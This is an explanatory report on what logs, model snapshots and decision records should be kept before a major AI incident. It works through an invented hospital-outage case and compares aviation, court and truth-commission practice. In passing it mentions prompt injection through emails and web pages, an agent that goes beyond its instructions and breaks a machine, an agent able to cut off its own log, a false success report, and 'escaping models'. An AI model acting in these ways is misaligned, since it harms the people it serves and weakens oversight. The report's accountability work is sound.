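# What Must Be Recorded in Advance for Accountability After a Major AI Incident

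## Why the evidence has to exist before the incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development or use of an AI system causes harm. Several kinds of official inquiry may follow a grave incident, but investigators can study only the records, machines and memories that still exist when they arrive. Software leaves less behind than most machinery does. A crashed aircraft leaves wreckage whether or not anyone planned for it, while an AI system leaves what its operators had set it to save, and they may replace the system itself within days. How much investigators can find out therefore depends on choices that companies and governments make beforehand, usually with other concerns in mind, such as storage costs or privacy.

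### What counts as a major incident

No agreed line separates major AI incidents from minor ones. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed terms for increasingly severe events in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). An "AI incident" is any event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. A serious incident causes greater harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster disrupts the functioning of a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The OECD's wording covers a "series of events", so small harms can add up to a serious incident.

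California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or badly injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a security breach could do documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and still fall below both figures. Under the European Union's AI Act, a single death is enough for a "serious incident", according to the definition quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The major incidents that lead to formal inquiries are towards the top of the OECD's scale. People die or essential services stop, often in more than one country, and no company can settle the matter privately with its customers.

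A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but happened not to. Aviation has long distinguished such events from those that do cause harm. *Defining an “AI Incident”*, from the AI Incident Database, gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which aviation authorities class as an "incident" if the crew puts it out quickly and as an "accident" if it burns them. The database, a public catalogue of AI failures, accepts both near misses and actual harm. The OECD classes near misses separately, as "AI hazards".

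### An invented case: the hospital outage

In an invented case, a company in one country, the *developer*, trains a *model*, which is a very large mathematical function that takes in text or other data and produces more of it. The model's response to an input depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*.

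Weights do nothing by themselves, so a second company, the *deployer*, surrounds the model with a *scaffold*, which is software that gives the model its instructions, connects it to tools, stores its memory and filters its inputs and outputs. The *system prompt* is the set of instructions that accompanies every use. When the scaffold lets the model run a command, read the result and choose the next command over many steps, the model and scaffold together are an *agent*. The deployer in this case sells hospitals an agent that maintains their servers by finding security flaws, installing fixes and restarting machines. The agent runs on computers that the deployer rents from a cloud provider in a third country. The users are the hospitals' technicians, who at first must approve every fix.

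A *log* is a time-ordered record that a system makes automatically as it runs, such as a cloud provider's list of who connected to which machine and when. A *transcript* holds everything from one run of the agent: the inputs, the actions, the results, and the *written reasoning*, which is the text many models produce as they work through a problem before acting (engineers also call it the chain of thought). Written reasoning may contain the false assumption that led to a bad command, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cautions that it does not always match the process that produced the action.

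Sixty days before the disaster, the deployer moves its service to a newer version of the model. On day −44, an engineer with a backlog of security fixes changes the scaffold so that the agent can install fixes without a technician's approval. On day −36, the agent locks one small hospital out of its laboratory system for twenty minutes. A technician restores it and emails the deployer, and no patient is harmed. On day 0, the agent installs a fix that shuts down the login systems of forty hospitals in five countries. Staff lose access to patient records and drug charts, ambulances go to other hospitals, and eleven patients die. Over the next month, doctors reviewing the notes conclude that the shutdown seriously harmed sixty more.

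Real organisations face pressure like that engineer's. In November 2026 a run of outages hit American banks, airlines and government networks, and a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told *Fortune* that botched security patches had caused the bank outages and one at the National Security Agency. AI tools now find software flaws faster than staff can safely fix them. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 internal staff, to patch flaws that a single model had exposed. Hospitals also worry about AI agents that nobody authorised, as Bettelheim (2026) described in *Health care's emerging risk*.

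Any part of such a system can be at fault, and even the people who built it may struggle to find the fault. Ezell and colleagues recount two cases from 2025. A change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise a South African political controversy in unrelated conversations. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. Investigators may therefore want a *model snapshot*, which is the weights together with everything else needed to run the system again as it was at the time, including the scaffold, the system prompt and the settings. With a snapshot they can attempt a *replay*, in which they put the preserved model in a reconstruction of the situation and test why it acted as it did.

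### Three kinds of inquiry

An *accountability process* is any formal inquiry into what happened and who answers for it. The hospital outage could lead to three kinds, each with its own central question.

An *accident investigation* looks for causes in order to prevent a repeat, and leaves legal blame to others. This model comes from civil aviation, where investigators follow Annex 13, the international rules for air accident investigation, and also examine near misses. In the hospital case, investigators would want to know what information the agent had when it installed the fix, and whether a technician would have stopped it. The United States has no standing body that does this for software. After the November outages, the affected institutions largely investigated themselves, as Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*.

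Courts and tribunals decide who is legally responsible. The families of the eleven patients might sue the deployer, which might blame the developer or the hospitals, and a prosecutor in one of the five countries might open a criminal case. In these cases, it matters a great deal who knew about the near miss on day −36 and who agreed to drop the approval step.

After disasters and scandals, public inquiries take up questions such as how institutions let the harm happen and what they owe the people harmed. So do *truth commissions*, temporary official bodies that establish the pattern and causes of grave past abuses and who was responsible, usually without the power to punish. Such a body would examine the health ministries that bought the same service and the regulators who may have received complaints about it, as well as the two companies. It would also hear from the bereaved.

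These processes compete for the same material. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American safety-critical industries and found few systems that try both to learn from incidents and to penalise those responsible, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. People who fear a fine are unlikely to volunteer their mistakes, so the deployer's engineer might talk freely to an accident investigator but say nothing to a prosecutor.

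### How evidence goes missing

At first nearly everyone suspects a cyberattack. On day 24, a hospital technician matches the time of the failure to the agent's activity. It takes a lawyer for the families until day 38 to work out which companies were involved and write to the deployer and the developer, demanding that they keep everything they have. By then the position is as follows:

| Record | Holder | What remains on day 38 |
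|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from the night of the outage | Deployer | Nothing; the system erases transcripts after 30 days |
| Transcript of the near miss on day −36 | Deployer | Nothing; it vanished on day −6 |
| Connection logs | Cloud provider | Nothing from day 0; the provider keeps 14 days |
| Model weights | Developer | A complete copy |
| System prompt and tool settings | Deployer | Only the new version; engineers overwrote the old one on day 2 to get the hospitals running |
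| Reasons for dropping the approval step | Deployer's staff | Memories of a phone call |
| List of the agent's commands on day 0 | Deployer | A spreadsheet from which an engineer removed "duplicates" |
| Technician's email about the near miss | Deployer | Intact; the company's lawyers refuse to release it |

Some of this evidence never existed. Nobody wrote down why the approval step was removed, so there is no *decision record*, a document made at the time that shows who decided what, on what information and over whose objection. The November 2026 outages left a similar gap. Forlini notes that staff may have failed to vet the patches properly, but it is unclear what information the AI tools had given them and whether it overstated the danger of waiting. Logs of AI agents can also be incomplete. Ezell and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent whose log consists of screenshots, which may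 not show that the user or the agent accepted a site's data policy in an earlier session.

Other records existed until a routine process deleted them, with no intent to conceal anything. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Companies have ordinary reasons to limit what they keep. Storage costs money, and an agent's transcripts from a hospital may contain many patients' details, which outsiders can sometimes trace to individuals even after a company removes the names.

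Someone may also alter or withhold evidence that survives. An engineer may tidy a spreadsheet without meaning harm, but afterward nobody can show what the missing rows contained. Two safeguards against alteration are a *tamper-evident record*, which is stored so that any later change can be detected, and a *chain of custody*, which documents who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. Neither helps when lawyers refuse to release an email, an obstacle outsiders often meet. In 2025 researchers reported a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that allowed hidden instructions in an email to extract confidential data. Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices didn't explain why the assistant had complied, so Ezell and colleagues could only list possible causes.

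Evidence of an incident may also be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of applications built on the model, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single actor can see all of it. In the hospital case, the lawyer did not know on day 38 that the cloud provider existed.

### Retention duties and preservation orders

The lawyer's letter is a request for something that courts and regulators can require with a *preservation order*. This order, which lawyers also call a litigation hold, is an instruction to stop deleting existing records, triggered by an event or a lawsuit. A *retention duty* is a standing obligation to create or keep a record before anyone knows that it will be needed. Airliners carry flight recorders because of a retention duty, and the recorders run on every flight, including the millions that land safely.

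In the hospital case, the letter arrives on day 38, when a 30-day deletion cycle has left the deployer with transcripts only from day 8 onwards. These cover neither the outage nor anything that led up to it. A letter on day 24, when the technician made the connection, would have saved the transcripts from the night of the outage six days before they were due to be deleted. Even a court order served during the outage would have preserved transcripts only from day −30 onwards, and the near miss and the removal of the approval step both happened before then. No order could have produced the decision record, because nobody wrote one.

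Delays of this length are common. Microsoft traced its November 2026 outage to a defect introduced by a fix in July, four months earlier, according to Hanson. An order to preserve evidence also requires someone to realise that there is something to preserve. In late May, OpenAI staff noticed the first signs of the agent activity behind the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, but the company did not understand what was going on until some seven weeks later (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

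A retention duty has the opposite difficulty. Whoever writes it must specify what to keep without knowing which disaster is coming, and cannot sensibly require companies to keep everything. They must first list the questions that accident investigators, judges and commissioners would ask, then work out which records could answer them. These are system logs, model snapshots, records of human decisions, and the testimony of people who were there. The next steps are to protect the records from loss and from the interests of whoever holds them, and to check which ones the law already obliges companies to keep. Only then can a legislature or regulator decide what more to require. Some of this has to happen across borders. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) urged governments to agree on a single form for incident reports, with 29 criteria,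 before each sets up its own scheme, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be costly and inefficient. Without a common form, the five health ministries in the hospital case would be comparing five different ones.

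## What accident investigators would ask for

Civil aviation has the most developed practice for investigating accidents, and its history shows which records investigators rely on and what they do when one is missing.

### The steps of an aviation investigation

Annex 13 is part of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, first published it in 1951, and the current thirteenth edition is *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024). The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work as an independent agency that does not write regulations or punish anyone.

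Investigators first secure the site so that nobody disturbs the wreckage before they have documented it. A major American investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from up to a dozen organisations, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. These organisations, known as parties, usually include the airline and the manufacturers, whose engineers know the aircraft best. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, is always a party. The NTSB picks the others, and it alone analyses the facts, determines the probable cause and issues recommendations (NTSB, 2024).

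Specialists then read the flight recorders. Annex 13 calls for this without delay. For a period of quarantine rules, ICAO's *Delay in read out* suggested that officials hand the recorders over at the airport and fly straight home. Investigators have to reconcile different clocks to build a timeline. In the United States, they use the time codes on air traffic control tapes to work out when each sound in the cockpit occurred.

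Once investigators have a timeline, they list possible causes and look for evidence that would rule each one out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) publishes the basic facts after about a month and its finding of probable cause after one to two years, according to its *Media Resources*. It can issue safety recommendations at any point, and regulators and companies are free to reject them.

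### The two flight recorders

An aircraft's flight data recorder logs measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading, and the state of systems such as the flaps and autopilot. The cockpit voice recorder records the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and the sounds around them. According to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, investigators can often work out engine speed from these sounds alone.

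Flight data can show that an aircraft descended, but rarely whether the pilots meant it to or how high they thought they were. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco instead of the runway, and flew over two aircraft on it before climbing away. By the time the airline understood how serious this was, the voice recorder had overwritten the audio. According to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), investigators still identified several safety problems but had no direct evidence of how the crew made its decisions or perceived its surroundings.

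The list of measurements, which engineers call parameters, grew slowly and mostly after crashes. *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) recounts that American regulators ordered airlines to carry recorders twice in the 1940s and withdrew both orders because no suitable device existed. The rule that lasted, from 1957, covered altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration over time. Needles scratched the readings onto metal foil that moved about six inches an hour, so an entire accident might occupy a tenth of an inch. For decades the NTSB and its predecessor asked for more parameters, and the FAA repeatedly refused, citing cost.

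After two fatal Boeing 737 crashes, the NTSB asked for flight recorders to log both the pilots' control inputs and the resulting movement of the control surfaces, so that investigators could tell a pilot's action from a mechanical fault. The FAA agreed in 1997, and airliners built after August 2002 must record 88 parameters. Some record far more. *The Evolution of Flight Data Analysis* (Campbell, 2021) lists over 1,000 parameters for the Airbus A380 of 2007, compared with five for the Boeing 707 of 1958.

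Flight recorders also depended on the aircraft's power. Both recorders on Swissair flight 111 stopped nearly six minutes before it crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. American and Canadian investigators then asked for voice recorders with their own ten-minute power supply. An AI agent that maintains servers could similarly cut off its own log if the log sits on a machine that the agent can shut down.

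### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024 a *door plug*, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The flight data recorder held the whole flight. The voice recorder kept only the latest two hours and continued running after the landing, overwriting the audio of the accident. Under the airline's manual, pilots should have cut its power, but nobody did so in time. The surviving audio begins about 80 minutes after the plug came off, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025).

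The captain and a flight attendant had repeatedly tried and failed to speak over the interphone. Without the audio, investigators could not tell whether the equipment, the procedures or the training needed fixing.

Investigators learned much more about why the plug came off. A pressurisation warning light had come on during four earlier flights, so they read the memory in the pressure controllers. The data pointed to a faulty microchip, but in the flights they could check, the backup controller had taken over and cabin pressure had stayed normal. Four bolts should have held the plug down. Investigators never found them, but the bolt holes lacked the damage that would have occurred as the plug forced its way upward, so the bolts must already have been missing. The airline had done no work on the plug, so the bolts must have gone missing at Boeing's factory.

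Workers there had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a contractor could replace some rivets. Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever anyone disturbed a finished installation, and that record would have prompted someone to refit the bolts and an inspector to check them. Boeing had removal records for 62 other times workers had opened or removed a door plug since 2018, but none for this one.

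The investigators pieced together a rough timeline from badge scans, staff text messages and a tool for tracking production delays, all of which existed for other reasons. A photograph that one employee had texted during a discussion about refitting the cabin interior showed the plug closed with no bolts in the three visible positions. The NTSB never established who opened or closed the plug. It also planned to survey Boeing's safety culture, but a strike delayed the survey, and by December 2024 the board judged that the answers would no longer describe the factory of September 2023.

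The NTSB recommended 25-hour voice recorders in 2018, and since then overwritten audio has hampered more than 20 of its investigations. In May 2024 Congress required the recorders on new airliners within a year and on existing ones within six years. In February 2026 the FAA issued a rule extending the requirement to other newly built aircraft. A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one, and international standards had already required it on large new airliners from 2021. The American delay therefore had little to do with technology or cost.

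### Software as a witness: the Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
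|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar, a laser sensor) | Nowhere; stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere; stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere; stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
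| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around her |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; an alarm sounds |

The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash. But each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the history of her movements, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

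Another of Uber's design choices, a one-second pause before any emergency response, affected the last 1.2 seconds. The pause was meant to prevent hard braking for false alarms. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit. Its designers had not set it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it planned a gradual slowdown and sounded the alarm. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour. Video from inside the car showed that she had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash.

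The forward-facing video made the road look very dark, so investigators checked the video by visiting the site at the same hour on later nights. They found that a person could see much further than the video showed.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Sensor logs record neither, so investigators had to examine how the company trained operators and ran its tests. American law keeps the board's reports out of civil damages cases, so a court needs its own evidence.

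Uber gave the investigators the data and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had detected. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, was less open after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about twenty feet. Cruise had video of all this. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise staff had shown it the footage only up to the first stop, and it suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise disputed that account. A law firm it hired reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that connection problems had interfered in some meetings and staff had not pointed out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal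 prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Officials who rely on a company's screen-share can miss what a copy of the file would show them, so a duty to keep recordings needs to come with a right to copy them.

### The list for an AI agent

Ezell and colleagues offer a method for drawing up the equivalent list for AI agents. They sort the possible causes of a failure into three groups and ask which record would test each one.

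- *System factors* are choices in development and design that stay the same from one use to the next, such as the training data, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffold.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the occasion. They include an ambiguous request, a broken tool, or a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may miss an input (observation), misjudge what the input means (understanding), choose a bad course (decision-making) or carry out a good one wrongly (action execution). The terms describe behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

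Several factors usually combine to cause an incident. If a hidden instruction on a web page hijacks an agent, the page is a contextual factor and the filter that failed to block the instruction is a system factor. The distinction is useful mainly because different people can fix each factor.

In the hospital case, investigators might start with five hypotheses about why the agent installed the fix that shut down the login systems:

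| Hypothesis | Factor | Record that would test it | Position on day 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newer model takes more risks than the old one | System | Developer's notes on what changed; replays with both versions | Weights survive, but the original prompt and settings do not |
| The change on day −44 removed more checks than the engineer intended | System | Version history of the scaffold | Engineers overwrote the old settings on day 2 |
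| The notes supplied with the fix did not mention login systems | Contextual | The text that the agent read | Transcript erased; the supplier may have edited its web page |
| A tool reported success when a restart had failed | Contextual | Tool results; state of the servers before and after | Transcript erased; hospitals may have their own server logs |
| The agent read a warning and went ahead anyway | Cognitive error | Written reasoning beside each command | Transcript erased |

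Investigators need the transcript to test the last three hypotheses. Its list of commands serves roughly the same purpose as a flight data recorder, and its written reasoning is roughly equivalent to a cockpit voice recorder, though Ezell and colleagues have reservations about that reasoning. Replays cannot replace a missing transcript. They might show that the newer model ignores warnings in one run out of fifty, but not that it ignored one on day 0, or that there was a warning that day.

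Small versions of this accident have already happened. Ezell and colleagues cite a researcher who asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network and then walked away. The agent connected, then made changes he had not asked for and left the machine unusable.

They advise storing complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component by default, and keeping them longer in settings where an incident would be more severe, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A hospital would surely be such a setting. They would let companies set a limited initial retention period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary, but in the hospital case the extension would have come too late.

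The framework also leaves out supervision and company policy, which mattered in both the Alaska and the Tempe investigations. Ezell and colleagues drew on aviation methods that trace an accident from the act itself up to that level, but their own categories stop at the design of the system and its surroundings. Dropping the approval step would count as a system factor, but the framework has no place for the backlog behind it or for whether any manager knew. An investigator would need to add decision records to the list.

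### Where aviation is a poor guide

In aviation, wreckage can make up for missing paperwork. Boeing had no record of the bolts' removal, but investigators could still tell from the metal that they were missing. An agent's error leaves no trace in the model's weights, which are the same before and after the outage. The damaged servers may show which command caused the harm, but not what the agent had read beforehand.

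An airline accident usually involves one aircraft, but copies of one AI model may be working for thousands of customers at once. In the hospital case, failures occurred at forty hospitals on the same night. The response is more complicated because other customers' copies keep running while investigators work. But if a snapshot has been preserved, investigators can test the system that failed as often as they like, which aviation investigators cannot do. After the Alaska accident, for example, they studied the intact plug on the other side of the aircraft as a stand-in for the one that had failed.

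They would have to move quickly, though, because the software may be changed soon after an incident. After the Tempe crash, Uber altered its system to remember an object's movements and to brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. These changes made the cars safer, but they also meant that the system on the road was no longer the version involved in the crash. In aviation, the damaged aircraft is kept in a hangar, but a deployer that has to restore service at forty hospitals will repair the faulty system itself, altering the evidence, unless someone has arranged to copy it first.

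Harm from AI can also come to light long after its cause. Twenty-five hours of audio is enough when people know within a day that something went wrong, and two hours failed largely because they often took longer than that to learn of an incident. An AI system that gives subtly bad medical advice might do harm for months before a doctor sees the pattern. Even in the Alaska case, the decisive events took place more than three months before the flight, and the evidence for them came from factory files and phones. The retention period for AI logs should vary by use, depending on how long harm is likely to take to appear.

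### Proposals for an AI investigation board

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board for the United States, modelled partly on the NTSB. Ezell and colleagues propose a looser arrangement in which governments build the technical capacity to investigate causes and require companies to keep and share the data. The main advantage of a separate board is its independence from everyone whose conduct may be in question. The NTSB criticised the FAA's oversight in the Alaska case and Arizona's transport department in the Tempe case, which a regulator investigating its own industry would have found harder. Companies have little incentive to publish the findings of their internal reviews.

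Opponents of a general AI board can point out that existing bodies already cope. The NTSB analysed Uber's software without a special AI agency, and a health regulator would understand drug charts and ambulance diversions better than such a board would. Expertise is also scarce, and Ezell and colleagues worry that regulators with access to confidential data may lack the skill to analyse it. A board would therefore rely on developers' own engineers, as the NTSB relies on manufacturers. But in June 2024 Boeing gave journalists details of the Alaska Airlines investigation without permission, and the NTSB stopped sharing new investigative information with the company. A board that had to exclude the developer might lose the only people who understood the model.

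The Cyber Safety Review Board, the closest the United States has come to such a body, is not an encouraging precedent. The government set it up in 2021 to study major computer security failures. Its members included technology company executives, and it had no power to compel evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

Most of these objections are to a weak or badly staffed board. A small permanent team with legal authority to copy records, which joined whichever agency was already investigating, would address several of them, though not the shortage of experts. Neither a new board nor an existing agency could have recovered the hospital transcripts, so a duty to retain records would be useful even if no government creates the board.

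## What courts and tribunals would ask for

A court can order someone to pay damages or send them to prison, so it needs more than an accident investigator does. It must find a particular person or company responsible, based on evidence that the other side has had a chance to challenge.

### Probable cause and proof of guilt

The NTSB's "probable cause" is the most likely explanation of an accident. Civil courts apply a similar standard, requiring people who sue for damages to show that their account is more likely true than not. To convict, a criminal court must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and for most serious crimes it must also decide what the defendant intended, knew or ignored.

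In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official investigation blamed the company's managers as well as several of the crew. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers had dismissed the idea in sarcastic notes, which survived. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the judge stopped the trial in 1990. English law at the time allowed a court to convict a company of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to be treated as the company itself was personally guilty, and the prosecution could not show that anyone was. Parliament relaxed the rule in 2007. A court can now convict a company for a gross failure in how its senior managers organised its work, but it still has to establish what those managers did.

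### What a court must find

The details vary by country and by type of case, but a court usually has to settle five matters, which lawyers call elements. In the hospital case they would look something like this:

| Element | Question for the court | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | What shut down the login systems, and who let the agent install fixes unsupervised? | Transcript from day 0; history of changes to the scaffold, with the name of whoever made each one |
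| Causation | Would a technician have stopped the fix? Would the eleven patients have lived? | Technicians' past approvals and refusals; medical notes; ambulance logs |
| Knowledge or negligence | Who knew about the lockout on day −36, and what would a careful company have done about it? | The technician's email; a record of who opened it; the developer's and deployer's test results |
| Attribution | Did the engineer act for the company, and did a senior manager agree? | Rules on who may approve changes; a decision record |
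| Damage | Who suffered harm, and how much? | Hospital records, including notes that staff made on paper during the outage |

The act has to be human, because a court cannot try an AI agent. The transcript would show which command did the damage, but the families' case would be about the engineer's change on day −44 and the company's failure to reverse it after day −36.

Causation is hard to prove. If technicians had approved the previous thousand fixes within seconds of seeing them, the deployer's lawyers would argue that the approval step would have made no difference. If technicians had refused one in twenty, the families would have a much stronger case. Neither side could prove its point unless the approval tool had logged refusals as well as approvals, and few engineers would think to keep that log for use in court.

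To establish what a defendant knew, a criminal court may want to see who opened a warning as well as who received it. In 2017 the English Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction of Honey Rose, an optometrist who had failed to look at images that would have revealed a boy's fatal illness. The judges considered what risk she could have foreseen from what she actually knew, not from what she would have learned by doing her job properly. By the same reasoning, a manager at the deployer who never read the technician's email might escape a manslaughter conviction, but a civil court could still find the company negligent for leaving safety complaints unread.

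### The defendants' own documents

The best evidence of what people knew is usually something they wrote themselves. After the Second World War, the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried the surviving leaders of Nazi Germany largely on their own documents. Allied armies had found these in military headquarters, government buildings and salt mines, buried in the ground, and behind false walls. The judges noted that the defence had challenged the documents' authenticity in only one or two cases.

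One of them was a memorandum by Friedrich Hossbach, Hitler's military adjutant, about a meeting on 5 November 1937. Hossbach recorded Hitler's plans to expand Germany by force and listed who attended. Three of them, Hermann Göring, Erich Raeder and Konstantin von Neurath, were on trial at Nuremberg eight years later and could hardly claim they hadn't known about the plans. The equivalent in the hospital case would be minutes of the phone call in which the deployer dropped the approval step, with a list of who took part, but all that remains is some people's memories of the call.

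Prosecutors at Nuremberg were unusually lucky in the records they could get. The people who wrote the files had mostly not expected to lose the war, and the armies occupying the country could search any building. Companies that expect lawsuits have a strong reason to write less down, and courts mostly depend on them to hand over what they did write.

### Collecting before there is a court

Sometimes no court is ready to hear a case while the evidence is fresh. Syria never joined the International Criminal Court, and in 2014 Russia and China vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have referred the country's civil war to the court. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly therefore created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), an office that collects and preserves evidence but does not prosecute anyone. It serves courts that already have jurisdiction over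 the crimes and courts that may gain it later. By 31 January 2026 it had received 544 requests for assistance from 17 jurisdictions, according to its *Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2026).

Governments, UN bodies, campaign groups and witnesses supply much of the material. The IIIM's 2024 study of torture in more than 100 detention facilities drew on over 300 interviews, medical evidence and the Syrian government's own documents (Global Issues, *Report exposes systematic torture in Syrian detention facilities*, 2024). After the Assad regime fell in December 2024, the office could start gathering evidence inside the country, though its regular budget has not grown since 2020.

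A similar office could be useful after an AI disaster that crosses borders. In the hospital case, a neutral body could hold copies of the logs and weights while courts in five countries argued, possibly for years, over which of them could try a developer based in a sixth. But the General Assembly set up the IIIM more than five years after the violence began, so for evidence from those years it depended on what survivors, activists and officials had kept. A prison system produces registers and medical files as it runs, but a deployer that erases transcripts after 30 days would leave such a body very little to collect.

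### Showing that a record is genuine

Before judges rely on a record, they want some assurance that it is what it appears to be. Lawyers call providing this assurance *authentication*. The American federal rule, quoted in Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025), sets a modest test. Whoever offers an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim. International courts have often been flexible too. The rules for the later Nuremberg trials freed judges from technical rules of evidence but required them to let the other side question a document's authenticity.

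Digital files are easy to alter, so their chain of custody has become more important. The *Berkeley Protocol* is a manual from the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and the University of California, Berkeley, for people who gather evidence of atrocities from public internet sources, such as social media videos. According to the manual, prosecutors must typically establish both the authenticity and the chain of custody of such material, and courts cannot treat it as reliable if investigators collected or stored it by unsound methods. According to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*, the International Criminal Court wants each digital item to come with its custody history in chronological order, the identity of the source, and the original author and recipient.

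The deployer's spreadsheet of the agent's commands, which has missing rows, would be weak evidence by these standards. A judge might still admit it, but the families' lawyers would ask the engineer about every gap. A copy of the raw log made by an outsider on day 1 would be far harder to challenge, especially if it had technical seals.

A genuine record can still contain a false statement. Suppose the agent wrote "login servers checked, all working" a minute before the shutdown. An authentic transcript would prove that the agent wrote this, but not that the servers were working or that the agent had checked them.

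Replays raise a different problem, because they create new AI output for the trial. American judges have been considering how to handle such evidence when no expert vouches for it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that courts usually guard against unreliable witnesses through cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI process. His committee's draft rule would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In May 2026 the committee decided to study the draft further before recommending it. A court that applied such a standard to a replay would want to know whether the expert had the original prompt and settings, which nobody has in the hospital case.

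### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The Post Office trials in Britain show what can happen when one side controls the software and all the records about it. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu built for it. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make good any shortfall that Horizon reported. Many who could not explain a shortfall ended up in court, often because the Post Office itself prosecuted them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

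Fujitsu held two sets of records that could have helped defendants. The *audit data* was a stored copy of the transactions from each branch's counters. The *Known Error Log* was a list of faults in the system, with their symptoms and workarounds, kept by Fujitsu's support staff. A defendant needed both, because the audit data could show what had happened in a branch and the error log could show whether Horizon was known to produce the same result by itself.

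The Post Office could request extracts of the audit data, but its contract covered a limited number each year, and it did not always check the data before blaming a branch. The summary reports it used instead could be misleading. In 2013 Helen Rose, of the Post Office's security team, looked into a cancelled payment at a branch in Lepton. The records seemed to show that the subpostmaster had cancelled it, but Horizon had done so automatically while recovering from a failed connection. A hospital technician could face the same problem if the agent ran under the technician's login, because the server's log would list the agent's commands under the technician's name.

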